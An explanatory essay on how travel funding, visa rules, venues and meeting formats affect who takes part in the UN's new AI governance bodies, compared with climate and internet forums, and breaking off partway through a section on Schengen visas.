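# How travel money, visas, venues and meeting formats decide who shapes AI governance

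## The meetings, and the steps between an invitation and a voice

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, agreements and institutions through which governments and others try to steer how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Much of the international work happens at meetings. Officials, researchers, company staff and campaigners travel to a city, hear a scientific report and make statements, and then a chair or secretariat writes up the result. The United Nations now has two bodies for this work, a scientific panel whose members took office in February 2026 and an annual conference that first met that July.

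Expertise and political weight do much to decide who takes part in AI governance meetings, but so do who pays the fare, whether the host country grants a visa, which city the organisers choose, and whether people who stay at home can speak over a video link. Climate and internet meetings have run for decades and left long records of how these factors affect participation. AI meetings have barely begun to build such records, so judging them means arguing partly by analogy. The analogy is limited because the forums differ in who may come, who may speak and what they produce.

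### The climate and internet forums

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published research on climate change. Two UN bodies founded it in 1988, and its members are 195 governments. Governments and observer organisations nominate scientists, an elected bureau chooses authors from among the nominees, and the authors spend several years drafting without pay from the IPCC. Government delegations then meet in a full session, called the plenary, and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Observers may attend, and may speak if the chair calls on them, but only governments can accept or object to a sentence. The result is a technical consensus, meaning an agreed expert statement of what is known, how confidently, and what remains disputed.

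Governments negotiate at the UN climate conferences, or COPs (Conferences of the Parties to the 1992 climate convention). The parties are 197 states and the European Union. They have never agreed on a voting rule, so they adopt decisions by consensus. A delegate can therefore hold up a text, but only if they are still in the room at the end. Charities, universities and business groups attend as observers, with a limited number of badges. They can sit in on open meetings and sometimes get a few minutes to speak. The conferences produce formal decisions and, occasionally, a treaty such as the 2015 Paris Agreement.

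The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) has met every year since 2006. It grew out of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN summit held in 2003 and 2005. Anyone may register, including individuals with no organisation, and in most workshops a student can speak after a minister. The forum produces session reports and short "messages", but participants negotiate nothing. Any influence it has comes from people using what they heard after they go home.

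### What resolution 79/325 set up

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has a vote, created the two AI bodies: a panel to write assessments and a yearly dialogue at which governments and others discuss them. The founding resolution, 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), covers only non-military AI.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel) has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They may set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. Joining the panel requires appointment. The Secretary-General recommended the members, and the General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations. The panel must submit one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive"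 summary report to the Assembly each year, and may also issue thematic briefs. Its co-chairs hear the views of member states up to twice a year. A large difference from the IPCC is that the resolution includes no step at which governments approve the report's wording, so a government can object to a sentence but has no formal way to block it.

The UN General Assembly gave the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the AI Dialogue) up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York, and left travel support to voluntary donors. The conference is open to all member states, intergovernmental organisations, UN agencies, companies, universities and civil society groups. Unlike the Internet Governance Forum, it does not let anyone attend in a purely personal capacity, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. For the 2026 session, the United Nations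 asked every applicant for a copy of a passport or identity card. Applicants from companies, universities and civil society also needed a signed nomination letter on official letterhead. The organisers reviewed each request before granting accreditation, which is permission to register for the meeting. Permission to speak was separate, and the United Nations' event website, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, had one registration page for attendees and another for speakers.

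Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary of each AI Dialogue. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the event describes the 2026 summary as the co-chairs' own observations, "not a negotiated outcome document", and says the absence of negotiation lets every country take part on an equal footing. The claim has some merit, since a small delegation that cannot follow four drafting groups at once loses less when nobody is drafting. On the opening day, ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) promised developing countries "full standing to shape outcomes", but without a negotiated text they can only hope that the two ambassadors co-chairing the meeting will take up their points.

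The 2027 session may be different because, under the resolution, its co-chairs must hold consultations among governments to agree "common understandings" on priority areas for international AI governance. Those understandings will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital policy. At that review, the Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the AI Dialogue continue on their present terms. Governments have reason to contest the wording of the understandings, so missing the consultations could disadvantage a government more than missing Geneva did.

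The AI for Good summit is older than these meetings. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, runs it in Geneva with the Swiss government and some 50 UN partners. It is part conference and part trade show, with robots on display and officials in attendance. Visitors need a pass, and the organisers put together the programme, which had more than 800 speakers in 2025 according to ITU's slide deck *AI for Good*. The summit produces standards projects, training schemes and statements. In July 2025 it also included a one-day "AI Governance Dialogue", which was ITU's own event and, despite the similar name, separate from the AI Dialogue that the General Assembly mandated. Its co-chairs closed it with a non-binding ten-point statement.

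### The participation chain

Between an invitation to any of these meetings and an effect on what comes out of it lie several steps: accreditation, funding, entry to the country, attendance, speaking, and effect on the text. A person who fails at one step never reaches the next. The chance of getting as far as speaking is therefore a product of conditional probabilities:

P(speaks) = P(accredited) × P(funded, given accredited) × P(enters the country, given accredited and funded) × P(attends, given entry) × P(speaks, given attendance)

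In an invented example, two groups of 100 people are invited to a meeting. Invitees in both groups have a 0.9 chance of accreditation and, if they attend, a 0.3 chance of a speaking slot. The chance of getting funding is 0.8 in the first group and 0.4 in the second, and the chance of being able to enter the country is 0.98 in the first and 0.7 in the second. Everyone who enters the country attends.

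| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 100 | 100 |
| Accredited | 90 | 90 |
| Funded | 72 | 36 |
| Admitted to the country, and attending | 70.6 | 25.2 |
| Speaking | 21.2 | 7.6 |

About 21 people speak from Group A and 8 from Group B. Nobody at the meeting has treated the groups differently, as both have the same rates of accreditation and speaking. The whole gap, a factor of 2.8, arises before the meeting, from a factor of 2 for funding multiplied by a factor of 1.4 for visas.

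If a reform changes only the visa step, raising Group B's entry rate to 0.98, the number of speakers rises from about 8 to about 11. Doubling the funding rate instead gives about 15. Doing both gives 21, the same as Group A. The combined reform adds more speakers than the two separate reforms do in total (13.6 against 10.6), because each change lets more people benefit from the other. Easier visas add about three speakers at the original funding rate and six at the doubled rate. A visa reform that seems to achieve little may therefore have failed only because few of the people it was meant for could afford to travel.

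Anyone putting real numbers into the formula needs the conditional entry rate, which is the rate among people who already have accreditation and money. A country's overall visa refusal rate also covers tourists, students and visiting relatives, and a conference delegate with a sponsor's letter may do better or worse than they do. Someone who expects a refusal may never apply for the grant, and a loss caused by the visa system then appears in the data as a funding loss. The chain also leaves out people who were never invited, because it starts at the invitation.

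People can avoid the middle steps by sending a written submission, which needs no fare or visa. The UN received 1,532 of them before the first AI Dialogue. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, by Aneja and Gupta (2026) of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, reports that more than half came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent the largest share. We would expect this if travel were a real barrier, but it proves little alone, since more than half of humanity lives on those two continents and writing to the UN is cheap for everyone.

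The last step, effect on the text, is the hardest to measure. At the IPCC or a COP, a researcher can compare drafts and see whose amendment survived. At the AI Dialogue, two people write the summary, and an outsider can seldom tell whether a particular speech influenced it. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) reports that the discussion groups at a follow-up meeting on 8 July 2026 agreed that AI governance at the UN had not been transparent enough about how contributions from outside government shape the outcome.

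### Registered, attending, speaking: the first AI Dialogue

Applying the chain to a real meeting requires knowing at least how many people registered, came and spoke. For the AI Dialogue of 6–7 July 2026, even the first two numbers are uncertain. Published figures for its size are 2,200, over 3,000 and over 4,200, and they probably measure different things.

The largest figure, more than 4,200 "registered participants", has the clearest origin. Estonia's ambassador Rein Tammsaar, one of the co-chairs, gave it in the closing session, along with 1,800 entities and close to 170 member states represented, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. At the opening, Tammsaar had welcomed "nearly 4,000 stakeholders", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. That day's press briefing, in the United Nations'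 *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, gave the number as more than 4,000.

Later accounts left out the word "registered". *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), mentions over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries. *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from the German political foundation FES, mentions around 4,000 people from more than 170 countries. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), written by three legal scholars for EJIL: Talk!, says the meeting "brought together" more than 4,200, citing the UN's FAQ page.

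That page now gives a lower number. The United Nations says the meeting had over 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 stakeholder entities. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, by the civil society project CADE, reports the same figures from the co-chairs' summary. Neither the UN nor CADE defines "participant". The wording and the order in which the figures appeared suggest that 4,200 people registered and just over 3,000 collected a badge, though this is a guess. If so, a little over seven in ten made it from registration to attendance.

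The odd figure is 2,200, which comes from the co-chairs' appearance at the follow-up meeting on 8 July. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), they spoke of having convened 2,200 participants from over 100 countries. The Initiative's event report, however, applies the same numbers to "the process", which could mean the consultations that ran from January. The figure could also be an early, partial count of badges or a mistake, so it should not serve as an attendance figure.

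The choice of total affects any group's calculated share. A contingent of 100 people would be 4.5% of a meeting of 2,200 and 2.4% of one of 4,200.

On the first morning, the organisers sent delegates without a seat in the hall to overflow rooms, where they could follow the proceedings on a screen. Even fewer delegates got to speak. The moderator of the thematic session on AI divides counted 43 speakers in three hours. In the closing plenary, only people who had signed up beforehand could speak from the floor, the microphone cut off automatically, and a co-chair asked everyone to email their statements whether or not they got to speak. No one has published a count of speakers by country to compare with the 163 delegations.

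### The 76% claim

When he opened ITU's AI Governance Dialogue in Geneva in July 2025, the agency's deputy head, Tomas Lamanauskas, said over 9,000 people were in the convention centre that day, up from 1,500 the year before, with "76% from developing countries". The 76% figure contrasts with most complaints about exclusion. The transcript is in Digital Watch's *Opening address of the co-chairs of the AI Governance Dialogue* (2025).

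If that is right, it is hard to argue that fares and visas simply keep the developing world out of Geneva. But the figure needs checking, because Lamanauskas did not say what it was 76% of. The remark came straight after a list of industry and academic participants, UN delegations, and ministers and regulators, and it could refer to all 9,000 people or only some of them. The ITU slide deck also gives nearly the reverse split for the 2025 summit, with "79% / 21%" for participants from "developed / developing countries". Since 79 is so close to 76, the likelier explanation is that someone swapped the labels, but only a breakdown by country would settle it.

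The total is uncertain as well. Al Mesmar and Bouverot (2025), in *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement*, reported more than ten thousand stakeholders from around 170 countries at the one-day event they had chaired. ITU (2025) reported over 11,000 people from 169 countries for the whole week, including a WSIS conference in the same building. ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026) gives a figure of over 12,000 people from 177 countries, which again covers two events. The AI Dialogue's participants can't simply be added to that figure, because ITU offered them a free pass to AI for Good and entry to the WSIS sessions, so the same person may appear in every count.

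Suppose that 76% is correct and refers to people. Whether it is a high number depends on what one compares it with. The usual measure is the representation ratio, a group's share of participants divided by its share of a stated benchmark. A ratio of 1 means that the group is present in proportion, and below 1 it is under-represented. Developing regions hold roughly 84% of the world's population. Against that benchmark the ratio is 0.76 / 0.84, or about 0.9, and developing countries were slightly under-represented. They make up a smaller share of UN member states, just under 70% if one goes by membership of the Group of 77, their negotiating bloc. Now the ratio is about 1.1 and they were slightly over-represented. The same crowd in the same building gets opposite verdicts. (With the slide's 21% taken at face value, both ratios fall to 0.3 or less, and the choice of benchmark hardly matters.)

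The right benchmark depends on the body and the argument being made. Population suits the argument that people who live with a technology should have a say in its rules. Member states are the natural comparison for a body in which each government has one seat. For a panel of scientists, one might prefer the share of qualified researchers, which would raise the ratio for developing countries because rich countries have a disproportionate share of such researchers. Readers have reason to distrust a ratio or percentage given without a benchmark.

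"Developing countries" is also a wide category. It includes China, India and Brazil, which have large AI industries and well-staffed ministries, as well as states with only a handful of diplomats to cover everything in Geneva. The category can have a ratio above 1 even if half its members are nearly absent. Where delegates live also complicates the count, because governments take part in the AI Dialogue through their UN missions. A diplomat from Malawi who already lives in Geneva raises the African share without buying a plane ticket or applying for a visa to attend. Nobody has reported how many of the 76% already lived there.

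A headcount gives everyone present the same weight. On the day Lamanauskas welcomed 9,000 people, 220 experts and policymakers met the co-chairs over lunch to work on the main questions and report back. The make-up of that smaller group would be most useful to know. Aneja and Gupta write of the 2026 meeting that putting officials, executives and campaigners in one room does not level the hierarchies between them. They also note that the United States stayed outside the AI Dialogue or at its edge. A count of delegations would record this as one absence out of 193, though most of the leading AI companies are based in the United States.

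## Who pays for the journey

People who travel to an international meeting need a fare, lodging and several days away from work. Governments and companies usually pay for their own staff. Small ministries, universities and charities in poorer countries often can't, so they depend on travel support, which is money from an organiser, a state or a foundation for the fare, lodging and daily costs. The IPCC, the UN climate conferences, the IGF and the AI Dialogue all offer some, funded by voluntary donations that can stop from one year to the next. The forums differ in who chooses the travellers, and most of the argument about donor influence is about that choice.

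### Three nights in Geneva

The IPCC's secretariat budgets 4,000 Swiss francs, about US$5,000, for each delegate it brings to a plenary, whatever the host city or the delegate's home country. The rate comes from the IPCC's *Cost implications of extending additional Trust Fund support* (2025). IPCC plenaries tend to last four days or more, so a three-night trip to Geneva may cost less, although Geneva is expensive, especially during a large conference.

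Suppose a researcher at a charity in a low-income country earns $500 a month. At the IPCC's rate, the trip would cost ten months' salary, or five if a cheap flight and a hostel halved the price. Even with a somewhat different salary, it would still cost months of pay. The World Bank classes a country as low-income if yearly income per person was $1,135 or less in 2024, so in any such country the trip at the IPCC's rate would cost more than four years of average income.

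Attending two days of statements in Geneva would cost the charity about as much as employing a colleague for most of a year. A sensible director might well refuse the trip even if the charity had the money.

### One delegate per country at the IPCC

The IPCC Trust Fund pays for one delegate from each developing country and each "economy in transition", the UN's term for mostly former communist states. The budget allows for 120 journeys per plenary, at a total of CHF 480,000. Governments choose their own delegates, so donors have no say over who travels. The IPCC's budget paper (2025) lists each government's yearly cash contributions since the fund began, so donors are easy to identify.

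Donors gave CHF 3.8 million in 2025, while the fund spent CHF 6.9 million. Its cash balance fell from CHF 17.8 million to CHF 14.7 million that year, according to preliminary figures from the IPCC (2026). Most of the fund's money goes to bringing people from developing and transition countries to meetings of all kinds. Bringing delegates to two plenaries costs only CHF 960,000 at the budgeted rate, about 14% of the year's spending.

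The United States accounts for much of the gap. It gave an average of $1.7 million a year under President Biden and nothing under President Trump, according to the Lowy Institute's *An IPCC funding crisis threatens the Asia-Pacific*. At CHF 4,000 each, the lost money would have paid for about 340 journeys a year, enough for nearly three plenaries.

In March 2026 the secretariat projected what would happen by the end of 2029 under three levels of spending if contributions stayed at their 2025 level.

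| Spending plan, 2026–2029 | Total cost (CHF million) | Fund's balance if donors keep giving 3.8 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| All meetings in person | 32.9 | Gone by the end of 2028 |
| Most meetings online from 2027, plenaries still in person | 26.2 | 3.7 million at the end of 2029 |
| All meetings online from 2027 | 17.4 | 12.5 million at the end of 2029 |

The secretariat wants to keep CHF 5 million in reserve to cover an orderly closure, so it regards the middle plan as inadequate too. At present contribution levels, the fund can keep that reserve only if it stops paying for all travel. Keeping all meetings in person without drawing on savings would require donors to give more than twice what they gave in 2025.

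The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, was calmer, telling Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* that the money should last through the current set of reports, to 2029, with risks in some "worst-case" scenarios. That is hard to reconcile with the table, since a donor total equal to last year's is hardly a worst case. Skea may have been counting on spending cuts or new donors. *Amid Financial Pressures, IPCC Unable to Find Common Ground on AR7 Timeline*, from the IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations, relays a gloomier judgement that the fund will probably run out soon without larger contributions, cuts, or both. Around the time of the June 2026 climate talks in Bonn, an IPCC official said that only 19% of the approved 2026 budget had arrived, according to the Pacific news service PINA. That figure is a warning sign, but governments may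 pay late in the year, so it doesn't predict the final total.

Money for fares does not guarantee that people come. The plenary in Lima in October 2025 drew about 300 participants, and 89 of the 195 member countries were represented, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), a reporting service on environmental talks. The budget allowed for 120 funded countries. Assuming the fund paid for one journey per country, at least 31 of those places went unused, and probably more, because some of the 89 were rich countries not eligible for support. A shortage of fares therefore cannot be the whole explanation for the absences. Other causes may have included visas, the long flight to Peru, or a ministry whose only climate officer could not leave for a week, but the attendance figures don't separate these.

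### The climate conferences and the IGF

The UN climate secretariat uses a trust fund of voluntary donations, separate from its core budget, to pay for delegates from poorer countries to attend its meetings. In 2025 governments agreed a core budget of 81.5 million euros for 2026–2027, up 10% on the previous two years, with China's share rising from 15% to 20%, The Express Tribune reported. That increase does not by itself pay for more delegates to attend. The trust fund usually supports one or two government delegates from each eligible developing country, depending on the session and on how much donors give. It was never meant for observers, so a charity from Malawi that obtains a COP badge still needs a sponsor.

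The IGF gives travel support to individuals chosen by its secretariat. For the December 2024 forum in Riyadh, applicants had to come from an eligible group of countries, such as landlocked developing countries, small island states or economies in transition. They also needed a record of active contribution to that year's preparations and a recommendation from a respected member of the community, according to a listing of the call, Opportunities for Youth's *Apply to Support Your Travel to the Annual Internet Governance Forum* (2024). First-time applicants and people who needed only part of their costs covered had priority.

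The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2024 Call for Travel Support* (2024) said the number of funded places would depend on the money available. The secretariat promised to balance the final group by region, gender, age and type of organisation, and could approach people from underrepresented groups directly. Applications closed on 10 September, about three months before the meeting.

The priority for newcomers widens access, but the required recommendation favours people whom insiders already know. Donors to the IGF's fund have little control over either rule.

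### What resolution 79/325 provides

The UN General Assembly dealt with money for the UN AI Panel and the AI Dialogue in two short paragraphs. Paragraph 10 asks the Secretary-General to arrange secretariat support "within existing resources and mandates". In UN budget language, this means the Assembly is adding a task but no money, so existing offices have to find the staff. Paragraph 11 encourages states, companies, foundations and others to support both bodies through publicly disclosed voluntary contributions, including for travel from developing countries. The regular budget sets aside nothing for fares, so paid travel depends entirely on donors.

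Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, noted that the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies had only a handful of secure posts and relied heavily on voluntary funding. The UN was also cutting its workforce at the time and planning to move staff from New York and Geneva to cheaper cities. This affects participation indirectly, because even when a sponsor pays the fare, somebody has to write the call, read the applications, issue the letters and answer the embassies.

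In June 2025, negotiators added the condition that contributions for travel be made public. The second revision of the UN General Assembly's draft resolution, dated 4 June in CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), already included a request for donors to offer travel support "through voluntary contributions". The third revision, of 24 June, added "that are made public in the interest of full transparency". The wording stayed the same in the July draft and in the resolution the Assembly adopted in August.

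The June revision also required candidates for the UN AI Panel to disclose conflicts of interest, which the draft had previously only encouraged. This suggests that negotiators were worried about hidden interests in general, including travel sponsorship.

The condition is limited, because a contribution can be public without anyone learning its size, whom it paid for, or how many applicants got nothing.

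### How the UN raised the money for 2026

The Digital Cooperation Fund, a UN fund set up in 2023, was responsible for finding sponsors for the first AI Dialogue. Its secretariat wrote in *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026) that it was raising money for "a limited number of eligible candidates from developing countries" to attend in person. By March 2026, a dozen governments and foundations had committed a total of $8.6 million to the fund, but that money covers several years and several programmes, including open-source software and digital public services.

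The fund and the AI Dialogue's joint secretariat then ran a worldwide call for applicants. The United Nations lists four organisations that answered its request for contributions:

- the ASEAN Foundation, which belongs to the Southeast Asian regional bloc
- FES
- the Heinrich Böll Foundation, like FES a German political foundation
- the Slovak foreign ministry

Slovakia was the only government on the list, though the German state finances most of the work of both German foundations. None of the fund's dozen donors is on the list. In its account of the results, the United Nations mentions only "selected participants". It does not say how many people the scheme brought to Geneva, and it gives no sums.

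If the AI Dialogue copied the IPCC and paid for one person from each of 120 countries at the same rate, it would need CHF 480,000 a year (roughly $600,000). This is about 7% of what donors had committed to the Digital Cooperation Fund for all its purposes. Most governments keep diplomats in Geneva and New York, so they need such a scheme less here than at the IPCC, and the money could go to researchers and campaigners.

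On 16 April 2026, less than three months before the meeting, 32 civil society organisations were still asking the co-chairs to find money for travel and for the equipment and broadband people need to take part from home. They cited the IGF Trust Fund as a model. Their letter, Derechos Digitales' *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also asked for visa assistance and details of financial support to appear in one place on the event's website.

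ITU sent its formal invitation to its member states, companies and universities on 5 June, with a registration deadline of 25 June and no mention of travel support. By then, one of the four sponsors, the Heinrich Böll Foundation, had already closed its applications. An academic who first heard of the meeting from that letter had a month to find a sponsor, get a visa and book a flight.

### The private routes

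The Washington office of the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which has ties to the German Green party, offered a fellowship for civil society experts. The foundation's *Global Majority AI Fellowship* required candidates to be based in a country that receives official development aid and to have experience in AI governance, digital rights, environmental justice or a related field. They could be activists, students, researchers, local officials or technologists, at an early or late stage of their careers. They had to apply both to the UN's call and to the foundation, with a CV and a statement of up to 300 words. The foundation's call did not set a number of places.

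The foundation offered to pay for international flights, airport transfers and up to three nights in Geneva, and to arrange registration and accreditation. The offer did not include meals, visa fees or lost earnings. The fellowship would cover most of the costs for the researcher on $500 a month, but several days of restaurant meals in Geneva could still take a noticeable part of a month's pay.

Applications closed on 18 May, seven weeks before the meeting (CADE, *Heinrich Böll Foundation launches fellowship for Global South voices in AI*, 2026). That is little time for selection, then a visa appointment, then a visa decision.

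The second private route, a project called MAP-AI, began outside the UN. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, rights groups, investors and academics, started it with a research centre at National Law University Delhi. The Initiative's *Enabling multistakeholder approaches to AI governance* (2025) announced the project in November 2025, three months before India's AI Impact Summit. The project aimed to support underrepresented voices at the summit, and the organisers brought close to 50 academics and civil society leaders from developing countries to Delhi, according to the Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva*. MAP-AI then turned to the July meetings in Geneva and paid for at least one participant in the AI Dialogue.

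That participant was the head of Digital Rights Nepal, a small Kathmandu organisation that works on privacy and free expression. Sidgel (2026), in *Can the majority world keep up in the AI race?*, called the meeting important and useful, and noted that many participants had come from developing countries. But Sidgel was disappointed that the agenda gave less attention to the realities of countries with little stake in AI development than to the promise of the technology. Sidgel also heard little about the environmental effects of AI, or about Indigenous communities, sexual and gender minorities and people with disabilities.

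In Sidgel's account, attending the meeting did not guarantee hearing one's own problems discussed there. Paying a delegate's fare helps only with attendance. But the account is one person's impression of a meeting with several parallel sessions, and another delegate may have heard more on these subjects.

### Do funders choose the voices?

Critics of sponsored travel say that whoever buys the ticket decides who represents the poor. A sponsor can select people who already agree with it, so it does not need to tell them what to say.

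An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that 100 campaigners from developing countries want to attend, and 30 of them think environmental damage is the most urgent problem with AI. A sponsor with a green programme funds ten places and gives eight of them to people from that group of 30. Ten more campaigners pay their own way to Geneva, and three of them share the environmental view. The view is now held by 11 of the 20 who attend, so the sponsor's selection has raised its share from 30% to 55% without changing anyone's mind or telling anyone what to say.

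Some features of the Böll fellowship fit this account. The foundation said that fellows could give input on issues central to "the global green movement", including ecology, labour and human rights. It expected them to be active with the foundation on social media before, during and after the meeting, and planned to use their profiles to amplify "important political messages". None of this is sinister, and it is better for a political foundation to be open about its politics than to hide them. But a civil society expert who thinks that AI safety rules matter more than ecology, or that her country needs more data centres, might reasonably guess that the place would go to someone else.

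It is also unclear who made the final choice. According to the United Nations, the joint secretariat selected the people whom the sponsors paid for. The foundation's call suggests that the foundation would choose from people who had applied to both bodies. The two accounts could both be true if the secretariat screened the applicants and the foundation chose from those who remained. This matters because selection by the secretariat is the main safeguard against a sponsor's preferences.

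Mishra and Manger make the related argument that rich sponsors, particularly technology companies, must not be able to turn funding for UN work on AI into political influence or privileged access. They are discussing much larger sums, for building AI capacity in poorer countries rather than for travel, and none of the four travel sponsors of 2026 was a technology giant. But paragraph 11 also invites the private sector to pay for travel, so an AI company could do so for New York.

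Defenders of the present arrangement can answer that, without sponsorship, a sponsored delegate's seat would realistically be empty. They can add that an open call lets anyone apply, that the UN's website names the sponsors, and that sponsors with different interests partly offset one another's influence. The first point is strong, because a Nepali campaigner favored by a foundation still knows more about Nepal than a delegate from Brussels does.

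The argument from disclosure is weaker in practice. Only contributors' names are public, so an outsider cannot tell whether the Slovak ministry paid for one person or 40. The list also leaves out at least one sponsor, since MAP-AI paid for Sidgel's trip but neither it nor the Global Network Initiative is among the four contributors. This does not necessarily breach the resolution, because the UN's list covers organisations that joined its own call, but it means that a donor can pay for delegates outside the UN's channel. The project's page, the Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI Governance (MAP-AI)*, introduces the two organisations that run the project, but its text does not identify the source of the money.

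Influence can also continue after the meeting. Sidgel's reflections appeared on the Global Network Initiative's blog. MAP-AI was one of five coalitions that wrote the Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), which gives joint priorities and recommendations for future sessions. A sponsor that pays for travel, publishes the traveller's account and helps to draft the collective position has three chances to shape what "civil society" appears to think, though it may use none of them improperly.

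The little evidence available weakly suggests that funded participants do not follow their funders. The Global Network Initiative has worked mainly on free expression and privacy, while Sidgel's complaints extended to the environment and disability. Sidgel did not criticise the sponsor, though the essay appeared on the sponsor's own blog, where such criticism would be unlikely. A proper test would compare the statements of funded and unfunded participants from the same countries, and check whether the funded ones held the same views before they applied. This would require the list of applicants, the list of people chosen and the sponsor of each, but the UN has put only the sponsors' names on its website.

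Donors plausibly influence who attends, but it is unproven that their funding changes what attendees say. The usual remedy is to pool the money and let someone else choose whom to fund, as governments do at the IPCC and the secretariat does at the IGF. Pooling prevents a donor from paying for a particular person to attend, but the choice is still not neutral. Governments may leave out their critics, and a secretariat may favour people it considers constructive.

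### Whether a second delegate is worth the money

In January 2024 IPCC members asked what it would cost to pay for two delegates per eligible country instead of one. The secretariat answered in October 2025 that funding two delegates at the plenaries that approve reports would add CHF 2.88 million over 2026–2029, and funding two at every plenary would add CHF 4.32 million. The cheaper option averages CHF 720,000 a year, about 19% of what donors gave the fund in 2025, when it was already spending far more than it received.

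A second delegate would be most useful at approval sessions. These run late and often past their scheduled end, and one person cannot follow two drafting groups at once or stay awake for both nights, so it makes sense to limit the extra seat to these sessions, as the cheaper option does. A larger delegation may still not get more of its wording into the text.

However, the Lima figures suggest that absent members should be the priority. Of 195 members, 106 were absent, so a second ticket would mostly help countries that already send someone and would do nothing for a government that did not use the first. Before funding a second ticket, the secretariat could ask the absent governments why they stayed away, which would cost almost nothing. If they are short of staff at home, paying for travel would not help much.

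At the AI Dialogue, ten more sponsored campaigners would raise a total of 3,000 participants by a third of one percent. They could still matter if they came from countries with no other civil society voice present, because a moderator who wants to hear from the Pacific can call only on someone who is there. But much of the work happens before and after the two-day visit. Diversa, an Ecuadorian organisation, argued in the Global Network Initiative's *Participation Doesn’t End When the Room Closes* that participation means shaping how people define problems, and it asked for support between sessions. Sidgel similarly wants developing countries to settle their priorities and build alliances before the New York session. In most low-income countries, a regional video call or a month of a policy officer's time costs far less than CHF 4,000 and may do more to influence the outcome.

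Travel is still useful. People who know nobody in a process seldom receive the draft or the invitation to the call, and they tend to meet the senders in the corridors at meetings. A sensible grant would pay for the trip and for some months of work around it.

### Money that lasts longer than a year

In March 2026, the IPCC's secretariat asked member governments to consider contributing for the first time, contributing more, or pledging funds for several years.

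A sponsor with three years of funding can choose participants early, which leaves time for visas and cheaper tickets, and can send the same person twice. The second trip matters because newcomers at a first meeting are still working out who drafts what. The Böll fellowship aims to provide some of these benefits. The foundation describes it as a bridge between Geneva and New York, but offers flights and a hotel only for Geneva. For 2027, it promises only to encourage fellows to take part in activities before the meeting.

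A pledge offers limited protection against funding cuts, as the American case shows. The US contribution to the IPCC fell from $1.7 million a year to zero when the president changed. A promise from the previous administration might have delayed the cut, but few governments can bind their successors' budgets, and the IPCC cannot sue for the money.

A reserve has protected the IPCC better. In 2025 contributions covered only 55% of spending, and without savings the secretariat would have had to cancel almost half its activities. At the start of 2026 it still had enough to cover two more years of spending at the 2025 level with no income. Donors to a new, smaller scheme could build a similar reserve by paying for two or three sessions in advance. At the IPCC's rate, 120 journeys a year for three years would cost CHF 1.44 million, less than the United States used to give the IPCC in a year and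 a half.

When a donor also chooses the recipients, multi-year funding gives its favourites several years to become the established voices of their region. This is a reason to combine multi-year funding with a common pool, and perhaps to reserve some places for first-time applicants, as the IGF does.

The AI Dialogue's terms may come up for review in the General Assembly's 2027–2028 session, so a foundation that pledges money for 2029 would be funding a meeting that may not take place. Donors can plan properly only for the New York meeting, which the United Nations has fixed for 3–4 May 2027 and for which it is accepting contributions on a rolling basis. If sponsors chose their participants by January, those participants would have about four months to get a visa, instead of the seven weeks or less that the Böll fellows had.

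## Who is allowed into the country

Participants whose travel is funded still need the host state's permission to enter. Most citizens of rich countries can attend a meeting in Geneva or New York with a passport and at most an online form. Most citizens of developing countries need a visa, and the consular officer decides mainly by looking at the applicant's money, job and family.

### From the invitation letter to the decision

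Geneva is in the Schengen area, a group of European countries with a common short-stay visa. A delegate who needs one starts with an invitation letter, which organisers normally issue only after accreditation. The applicant adds bank statements or a sponsor's promise to pay, travel and hotel bookings, and papers that show a reason to go home, such as an employment contract. The applicant then attends an appointment to hand in the file, give fingerprints and pay a fee. Root (2024), in *How visa laws hamper development work*, puts the fee at around $100.

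The visa fee is often the smallest expense. Stewart and Bishop explain in *Paper walls* (2025) that some applicants have no suitable consulate at home, so they have to fly to another country, pay for a hotel, perhaps take unpaid leave, and wait up to 16 days. Both work for IIED, a London research institute that trains new climate negotiators from the least developed countries (the UN's category for the poorest states). In 2025, one of its delegates could not apply for a German visa in her own country because of conflict, so she spent about $3,000 travelling abroad to apply. When Germany rejected her application, she stayed for more than three weeks to appeal and supplied the documents that the consulate had said were missing, but her appeal failed.

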